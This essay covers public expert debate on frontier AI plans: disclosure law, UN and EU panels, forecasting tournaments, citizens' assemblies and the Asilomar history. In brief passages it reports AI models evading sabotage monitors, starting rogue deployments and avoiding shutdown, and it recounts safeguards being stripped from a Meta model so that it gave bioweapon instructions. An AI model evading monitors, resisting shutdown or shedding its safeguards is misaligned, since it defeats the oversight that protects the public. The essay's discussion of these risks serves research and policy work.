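In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies needed an exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed one but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, and said agencies can easily withdraw guidance. The answers were anonymous and the Chamber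 gave no count, so this is a rough indication of expert opinion.

New guidance would fill a gap. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and didn't ask for views on new ones until February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say their companies' lawyers discourage cooperation because of antitrust risk. But guidance covers only what federal officials will do. It doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

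A compulsory disclosure law would help more. Felstead argues that if a statute ordered developers to stop at a certain threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy, and the same should be true of a statute that orders them to publish. Companies could still use the published plans to avoid competing, even without an agreement. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome weaker competition, but customers would pay more if companies also competed less on price.

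### One sentence, three tests

Suppose a law required Larkfield to publish this sentence:

> We intend to start training a model in March 2027 that can do most of our research. We estimate a 2 percent chance that it escapes our control, and we will stop for three months if it does.

The entries below are predictions, since no court has ruled on a law like this.

| Part of the sentence | Free speech | Trade secrets | Competition law |
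|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts in March | Fairly easy to compel, because the board has either decided this or not | Strong claim to secrecy | Low risk if every developer has to publish; higher if Larkfield volunteers it |
| A 2 percent chance of escape | Hard to compel, because it is an opinion on a disputed question | Weak claim, since rivals gain little from it | Low risk |
| A three-month stop | Fairly easy if Larkfield already has this rule | Weak claim | Low risk, because Larkfield decides alone |

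Legislators could fix the two difficult entries by requiring slightly less. Larkfield could then publish "the first half of 2027" and give the month to a regulator. Instead of a probability, it could publish which escape tests it ran and their results, which are facts about its product.

The last part becomes dangerous if Larkfield adds "provided that our main competitors stop too". Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development also depend on its competitors, but an explicit condition like Larkfield's turns a company's own decision into something close to an offer. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise says that a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from joint safety research by companies that set their own timetables. The safest solution is for the legislature to write the condition into law and apply it to everyone.

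### Europe

European law gives companies weaker grounds for objecting to disclosure. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to run a business, but legislators can limit both if the limits are proportionate. A court would therefore be more likely to weigh the 2 percent estimate against the public's need for it. The EU's trade secrets directive allows laws that make companies reveal information in the public interest, and the AI Act requires officials to protect any secrets they receive.

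European competition law is at least as strict about announcements as US law, because it also forbids "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement. In 2016, 14 container shipping lines promised to change how they announced price increases after the European Commission objected that the announcements might let them signal to one another. But European courts award damages only for actual losses, so a lawsuit like the one in California would be less of a threat there.

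## Why should experts discuss AI plans in public?

A law could make Larkfield publish its plan, but most readers would struggle to tell whether the plan was any good. Supporters of public expert dialogue want specialists with differing views to examine such plans in public, or at least with a published record. They argue that this would help readers understand the plans and make officials accountable for how they respond to them. Each step of this argument faces a serious objection.

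### The argument and its objections

AI plans are too technical for most people to judge alone. A legislator might need a statistician to explain how little an impressive-looking sabotage test proves. But the legislator may not be able to judge the statistician either, especially if the company sends a more fluent expert who disagrees. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He thought a novice could still check whether other specialists agree with an expert, who pays the expert, and how the expert's earlier claims turned out. These checks are easier when the expert has spoken on the record.

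The second premise is that the people with the best information work for the companies. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Outsiders talking among themselves would therefore lack facts. When a company briefs an official in private, though, the official has nobody at hand to challenge the company's claims.

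However, employees may say much less in public, where rivals could be listening and statements could lead to lawsuits. California is now suing OpenAI over assurances it gave the public. Jacob Coxon's account of executives' private fears supports both sides, since it suggests that people speak more frankly in private and that the public misses something important as a result. As a compromise, an outside evaluator can review the sensitive evidence and discuss its own conclusions publicly, as METR does.

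Experts also disagree widely, so an official who consults one or two of them privately may hear an unusual view without knowing it. Public discussion can create false balance, giving a fringe view the same time as a common one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff documented this in news coverage of climate change. In 53 percent of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it.

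False balance is less of a danger in debates about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because no comparable consensus exists. It could easily arise on narrower questions, such as whether a company's test measured what the company says it measured. An organiser could reduce it by polling a larger group of specialists beforehand and publishing how many hold each view.

The fourth premise is that public discussion exposes errors and interests that private advice hides. In September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, addressed the UN Security Council. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio told its members not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices". If he had said this to a minister in private, neither the companies nor anyone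 else could have replied.

But people tend to perform when they have an audience. A researcher who would admit a mistake to colleagues may defend it on television, and a politician may care more about getting a clip for social media than an answer. The Security Council speakers mostly gave prepared statements, so listeners learned that Bengio and the companies disagreed but didn't hear them question each other's reasons.

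Outside experts have interests too. Safety researchers may gain funding and influence when people are worried about AI, and many academics take money from AI companies. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that these companies have invested so heavily in think tanks and universities that the European Commission won't be able to manage conflicts of interest on its expert panel. Experts also have no special authority over how much risk society should accept, which is one reason some people would rather put such questions to citizens' assemblies. Public dialogue gives opponents a chance to point out experts' interests, but it doesn't remove them.

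Finally, officials would have to answer to a public that had heard the reasons for and against a plan. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a small example in November 2026 when he asked the country's AI Security Institute to publish its briefing letter to him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute wrote there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Because the letter is public, voters can ask Burnham to explain himself if he does little about it.

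Secrecy doesn't prevent alarm, even though warnings like this might cause it and lead to hasty laws. People learned of the missing plan for aligning superintelligence from a resignation and the online argument that followed, and nobody was there to explain how much confidence the claims deserved. Organisers can leave out details that would help an attacker, which are a stronger reason for secrecy than the risk of alarm.

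Most of these objections are stronger against live debate than against a public record. Fluency and showmanship matter less in writing, and a person who has a week to answer can consult the evidence. The loss of candour is harder to fix, and it was the main reason the US Senate gave for meeting in private.

### The Senate's closed forums

Between September and December 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums. More than 150 people took part, including company executives, academics, trade unionists and civil rights leaders. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman attended the first, along with more than 60 senators. The organisers closed all nine forums to the public and the press, including those on transparency and "doomsday scenarios".

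Schumer argued that a private setting would let senators learn and experts speak frankly. This was a reasonable aim, since many senators knew little about AI and might not have wanted to reveal that on camera. The guests also disagreed more than they might have at a corporate event. According to press accounts of the first forum, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said his team had spent $800 removing the safeguards from a Meta model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online.

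Outside specialists could have helped with this dispute. A biologist might have asked whether the instructions would work and whether they really were online in the same form. But the public heard of the exchange only through people who had been in the room, and there was no transcript to check.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both criticised the first forum for giving the heads of giant companies private access to lawmakers. Senators had to submit questions in writing and couldn't press an executive who avoided one. The day before, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had held an ordinary public hearing on AI with a law professor and witnesses from Microsoft and Nvidia, so the Senate had an open alternative.

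Schumer's office published the forum participants' written statements, and in May 2024 the four organisers issued a policy "roadmap". Readers can compare the statements with the roadmap, but they can't see which arguments the organisers found convincing or which claims participants failed to defend under questioning.

A similar meeting took place at the US Capitol in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises what about 80 officials, researchers and industry figures said there under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. In the summary, three unnamed speakers define AGI. One called it "scalable general cognitive labor", another stressed its power to deceive governments and armies, and the third focused on its ability to speed up AI research. Readers can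 weigh these ideas, but they can't make Goldman's checks on the speakers without knowing who they are.

### Forms of dialogue

An organiser who wants a more open discussion can choose from several formats, which differ in who takes part, what evidence the participants can see, and what record remains. The table describes how each usually works.

| Form | Who takes part | What they may see | What record remains |
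|---|---|---|---|
| Public briefing | The developer or agency, with outside experts asking questions | The published plan and whatever else its owner agrees to share | A recording, the documents and any written replies |
| Legislative hearing | Legislators and the witnesses they choose | Written testimony, and documents that a committee may be able to subpoena | A transcript and written answers to later questions |
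| Structured debate | Speakers for each side, and a moderator | Mostly public material | A recording, and sometimes an audience vote |
| Written exchange | Anyone the organiser invites or admits | Mostly public material, with time to check it | The full text of each argument and reply |
| Standing scientific panel | Experts whom governments or an international body appoint | Published research, plus confidential data if the law or a company allows it | A joint report, usually without the arguments behind it |

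A hearing is the best way to get evidence from an unwilling company, because a congressional committee can subpoena documents and lying to Congress is a crime. It is a poor way to examine a technical claim, since legislators ask most of the questions and often have only about five minutes each. A debate makes disagreement easy to follow, but it favors good speakers more than the other forms do. Written exchange is probably the best for finding errors, though few people read it. A standing panel can build expertise over years, but its members usually have to agree on a text, which may hide their disagreements.

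These forms can also be combined. For instance, the Brookings Institution sent participants a background guide before an expert dialogue in July 2026 and later published it as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), so people who hadn't attended could at least see what the participants had read.

### What exists now

Governments began building international forums for this kind of discussion at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU encouraged frontier developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023). In Context's *Britain's AI Summit*, Clara Maguire of the journalism nonprofit The Citizens objects to the summit giving large technology companies a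 forum to report to world leaders on their own voluntary commitments.

Several bodies now bring experts or governments together, but few have any means of making companies supply evidence.

| Body | Who takes part | What it produces | Must companies supply evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio, with advisers whom governments nominate | A published review of research | No |
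| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | A yearly report and shorter briefs | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies, academics and campaigners | A summary by the two co-chairs | No |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 governments, if they agree | An agreement planned for November 2027 | No; Britain is asking companies to be open |
| EU scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Advice and warnings to the EU's AI Office | Indirectly, through the European Commission |

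#### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned this report at the Bletchley summit. Its writers review published evidence on AI's capabilities, its risks and how to manage them, without recommending policies. They state many of their uncertainties and disagreements openly, which helps officials judge how far to trust a confident adviser. But they can't demand unpublished test results, and they don't examine any one company's plan in detail.

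#### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN created both bodies in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits them to civilian AI and tells the panel to assess existing research, but does not require companies to give the panel anything. The panel chose its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each round of reports, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, but governments and scientists get much more time to review its drafts.

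The panel also responded quickly to the Hugging Face break-in. Two months later, it warned in a brief that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). This is a useful precedent because the panel could assess a company's published plan in the same way.

But the panel has serious faults as a public dialogue. Ressa said that it included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). That protects it from false balance but hides disagreements that officials need to understand. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues make this criticism in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They add that the panel relies heavily on evidence from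 companies, even though it warns about companies testing themselves. They want the panel to publish minority views, summaries of its meetings, the evidence it receives and its replies to outside experts. Dignum is not opposed to the whole idea of the panel, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

Industry influence is another worry. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. Their knowledge may be valuable, and they can't outvote the other 36 members. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, though, the panel's findings don't need UN review or approval.

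The Global Dialogue is a much larger gathering. Its first full session, in Geneva in July 2026, attracted more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries, according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. Dividing two eight-hour days equally would have given each participant about 14 seconds to speak, so the organisers had also invited written submissions and received more than 1,500. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most others put safety first. Knowing these priorities is useful, but participants in a meeting of this kind can't question a developer closely about its training schedule. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

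The panel calls structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", but describes the existing summits and conferences as partial and ad hoc. It suggests the UN as one possible host for a continuous dialogue.

#### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles that he wants other countries to accept:

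- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third principles would support a public dialogue, but they concern risks and incidents, not what a company intends to build next. Burnham hopes for an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, and the AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the group's next meeting in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The United States, a G20 member, opposed a global regulator at the Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety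 rules* (2026). It might accept shared standards more readily than a duty to disclose.

#### Evidence without an audience

The EU's scientific panel has better access to evidence than any of these bodies. If the panel gives good reasons, the Commission can demand information from a developer on its behalf. Its members publish their interests but must keep what they learn confidential, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The UN's experts can speak openly, but they may never see the unpublished company evidence that the EU panel may see.

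### What a public briefing could look like

No existing body regularly questions a developer about its plan in public, so the following scenario is invented. It assumes that Larkfield has volunteered to take part, and it uses the plan from the legal example, with its 2 percent chance of escape and three-month halt.

1. Four weeks beforehand, Larkfield publishes the plan, its safety tests and a description of what it has redacted. An outside evaluator reads the full version and says publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's mind.
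2. A research office that works for the legislature asks 50 specialists what they think of the plan and publishes the count. It then picks three supporters and three critics from outside Larkfield, and lists who funds each of them.
3. At a three-hour session, Larkfield's heads of research and safety answer the experts' questions. The critics have to answer questions too, so that they can't simply list everything that might go wrong.
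4. Everyone has two weeks to correct mistakes and reply in writing to questions they couldn't answer on the day.
5. The office publishes the replies with a list of what remains in dispute. Each side checks that the list describes its position fairly.

Part of that list might read as follows.

| Question | Larkfield | Critics | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the monitors catch real sabotage? | They caught 96 of 100 planted attempts | A capable model would hide its attempts better than the testers did | A new test in which outsiders use a strong model to design the sabotage |
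| Is a three-month halt long enough? | Its longest investigation so far took seven weeks | Work could resume before anyone had found the cause | A rule that work resumes only when an evaluator confirms the cause and the repair |
| Is a 2 percent chance of escape acceptable? | The benefits to medicine justify it | Larkfield has no right to impose the risk on other people | No experiment; elected officials have to decide |

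The list would be more useful to a legislator than a verdict on who won. The first dispute requires another test, and the second requires a change to the plan. The third is a choice about values, on which Larkfield's engineers have no more authority than anyone else.

A briefing like this would take a lot of work, so an organiser would have to reserve it for the most important plans. Larkfield could also refuse to come, or send someone who knew very little. A legislative committee could then subpoena Larkfield, but a company forced to attend will probably let its lawyers write the answers.

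## Does expert dialogue settle disagreements or change decisions?

Suppose Larkfield comes to the briefing and answers every question. The specialists might agree more afterwards, or they might agree no more than before but understand better why they differ. The people watching might learn something, or an official might change a decision. Each of these four effects can happen without the others. In studies of AI risk, weeks of argument have produced very little agreement but a much clearer understanding of the disagreement. In the best-known case where public argument changed a decision about a new technology, the experts still disagreed when the decision was made.

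### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried to reduce disagreement between specialists and generalists about the risks facing humanity. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. They made forecasts alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and FRI rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

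The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), suspected that the tournament's participants hadn't argued for long enough. Many had perhaps never encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and AI was only one of a dozen subjects they discussed.

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a study that gave participants a better chance to persuade each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. In the study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

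| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI surpasses people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
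| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, but not all of that change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. They also agreed that very capable AI was coming. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

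These disputes came from different starting points. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly. They also distrusted long chains of theory and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group had in mind the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change somebody's mind about 2100. In one of their examples, a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some particular good news. The news would bring her estimate down to 6.2 percent, and its absence would raise it to 29.7 percent. The two possibilities average out at what she believes now:

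> 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would alarm the sceptics, and a no would reassure the concerned group. But the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 points to 21.5. METR's May 2026 report fell short of a clear yes, since it found that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

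Clarifying the disagreement can help evaluators choose what to test. The concerned group most wanted to know how alignment research would turn out, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power, so an evaluator who hopes to influence both groups will need different tests for each. Near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public discussion, would have changed few of these people's minds about catastrophe.

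The two groups may also have been closer on policy than on probabilities. One participant thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25 percent chance. Legislators could act on that view before experts agree on the probability.

FRI chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so experts with more moderate views might have moved further. The concerned participants came through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. They don't represent AI researchers in general.

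### Have views moved since?

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions forecast in 2022 had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later reached on three tests.

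| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

This is some reason to trust the superforecasters less when they expect AI to improve slowly. It is a much weaker reason to doubt their forecasts about extinction, because someone can misjudge how well AI will do on a mathematics test and still be right that killing everyone is difficult.

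FRI is surveying AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first paper, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. An official who consults only one expert can ask how sure that person is, but won't learn how much experts disagree. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

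In the spring of 2026, the panel estimated when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. The superforecasters had been less worried about extinction than the experts, but they expected this milestone slightly earlier.

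The old dispute may still be unresolved. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned group already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100. FRI has since asked the panel, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. If FRI repeats the question every year, it can show whether events change the minds of people whom arguments didn't persuade.

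### The Munk Debate

Experts also argue in front of audiences, partly in the hope of persuading them. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held one on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

Before a Munk Debate on existential risk from AI, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. By the end, only 3 percent had changed their opinions (Munk Debates, 2023). LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won because the side that gains votes is declared the winner, though nearly two thirds of the audience still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark.

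A small net change could hide many changes of mind. In an audience of 1,000, 670 people would have supported the motion at the start. The final vote would be 640 to 360 if 30 of them switched sides, or if 130 left Bengio's side and 100 joined it. The vote also groups very different views together. Someone who puts the danger at 1 percent could vote yes alongside someone who puts it at 50 percent, and some of FRI's sceptics might well have voted yes.

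The vote is an even weaker measure of what people learned, because a spectator might come to understand both cases much better without changing sides. The organisers could have measured learning by asking factual questions before and after the debate, asking for probabilities, and repeating the questions a month later. Even then, people who buy tickets to a debate about AI are not a representative sample of the public.

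Some of the people best placed to hold such debates have a low opinion of them. In 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts the case for AI catastrophe, to a public debate. Pinker replied in an open letter that in-person debates are confrontational and a bad way to find the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander agreed and admitted that he had mainly wanted to watch Pinker squirm. He then went through Pinker's arguments one by one and compared them with what Pinker had written since 2019. Comparing an expert's arguments with their earlier writing is one of the checks Alvin Goldman recommends to novices, and it is much easier to do in writing.

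### Citizens who question the experts

Most Americans are uneasy about AI before they hear from experts. In five national polls in 2026, 55 to 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). But Rose (2026) points out in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that people who want the government to act disagree about what it should do first and whom to trust with it.

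A deliberative poll is meant to find out what people would think if they knew more. The organisers survey a random sample, give everyone balanced briefing material, and bring them together in small groups. The participants question competing experts and then take the survey again. Their opinions can change a lot. At a 2019 event called America in One Room, more than 500 voters discussed national policy for a weekend. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there fell from 79 to 40 percent.

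Technology companies have used similar methods on a large scale, but for narrower questions. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a forum that Meta held with Stanford researchers in 2022, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more, each with over 1,000 participants, on topics such as how open chatbots should be with their users and how long they should keep data. In the first of those two, majorities in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations if users know about it.

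An answer like that can improve a product, but it doesn't settle whether Meta should train a more powerful model, because Meta didn't ask about that. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* criticizes public consultations at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies set the agenda and the results don't bind them.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trained a test model on them and found it less biased in some respects than its standard model. But a small internal team, advised by outside experts and Claude, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of consulting the public. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* argues that this work remained disconnected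 from OpenAI's decisions about releasing models.

Public bodies have sometimes made more use of what citizens told them. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator helped convene two juries of 18 people, who spent five days hearing from experts on whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate. The jurors generally preferred accuracy for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, and explanations for recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator drew on their reasoning when it told organisations in 2020 to fit explanations to the context. The juries met while officials were still writing this guidance, and answered a question it needed to settle.

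Larger assemblies have had mixed results. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters, who had the final decision on the main question, agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, the 150 members of a climate assembly had only President Macron's promise to pass on their proposals "without filter". The government then weakened many of the proposals, and the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

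### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026) that citizens should help decide how fast AI developers go. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies.

Landemore and Tang base their argument on a game called the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each could instead chase a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter chases a hare only after he stops trusting the others to stay. Landemore and Tang think a safe, shared slowdown is the stag and a temporary lead is the hare, both for companies and for the United States and China.

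Waiting becomes harder to justify as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 10 and a temporary lead at 4, and gets nothing if it waits while any rival races. With one rival, waiting makes sense if the company thinks the rival is more than 40 percent likely to wait too. With five rivals who decide independently, it must think each is more than about 83 percent likely to wait, because 0.833 to the fifth power is about 0.4.

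Landemore and Tang therefore want to raise trust, which they say requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification. But a rival company, let alone a rival government, has little reason to believe evaluators that a developer brought in to judge it by thresholds it wrote. An independent assembly is meant to be that witness.

A month earlier, Landemore had outlined how to build up to a global assembly. AI systems would first consult hundreds of millions of their users and, within months, produce a draft statement of what people want from AI. Groups would then debate the draft online in real time. National and local assemblies would follow, and finally a global one that could amend or replace the earlier versions. The result would have no legal force, but, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it might harm the reputation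 of governments that ignored it. Landemore concedes that AI users don't represent everyone, and that language models tend to compress the world's moral diversity when they summarise it.

#### Objections

The stag hunt may be the wrong model. If the company in the example valued a lead at 12 instead of 4, it would race even if it were certain that everyone else would wait, so trust would make no difference. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team that has promised to be safe is still tempted to cheat. An assembly could assure companies that their rivals are waiting, but it couldn't penalise a company that started racing.

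Citizens may also be unsuited to part of the job. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* describes assemblies as exceptionally well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but not to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. A pace limit involves both kinds of question. An assembly could decide that a 2 percent chance of losing control is too high, but it would need evaluators with access to Larkfield to tell it whether Larkfield's actual risk was 2 percent or 20 percent.

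The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, object to the focus on randomly selected panels and would rather start from publics that organise and fight over what they want. This is a serious point about power, because a trade union or a campaign can use the next election to punish a politician who ignores it, whereas the members of an assembly disperse when it ends.

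Governments might refuse to listen to experts. The United States opposes a global regulator. Twenty countries and the EU have called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on* in The Indian Express.

Slower attempts that involve citizens are already under way. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a global assembly whose founders decided to start with climate change. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI has recommended ways to bring citizens into the UN's next Global Dialogue. These projects seem more likely to inform officials about what people value than to reassure the US government about the Chinese government.

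### Recombinant DNA: from Asilomar to Cambridge

In the 1970s, experts and citizens changed how scientists used recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different species and growing it in bacteria. Biologists developed the technique early in the decade, and some worried that they might create a new disease or spread cancer genes. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and scientists largely complied.

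About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the paused research. Journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists argued about which experiments were dangerous, and lawyers warned them that they could be liable if anyone fell ill. Most participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments would be postponed. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was among the few who objected. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into rules for anyone it funded.

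The participants at Asilomar reached agreement, but they mostly shared a profession and wanted to get back to work. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

#### The hearings

The argument in Cambridge, Massachusetts, involved many more kinds of people. In June 1976, a local newspaper reported that Harvard planned to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Two Harvard biologists who opposed it, Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, took their concerns to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

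At public hearings that summer, Vellucci told the scientists to speak in plain language. He asked whether they ever made mistakes and whether they could guarantee that the work carried no risk. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, defended the laboratory, and Wald and others argued against it. In July the council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on such experiments while a citizens' board studied the question.

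The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). The board heard witnesses for months. At one session, scientists from the two sides questioned each other while the board listened like a jury.

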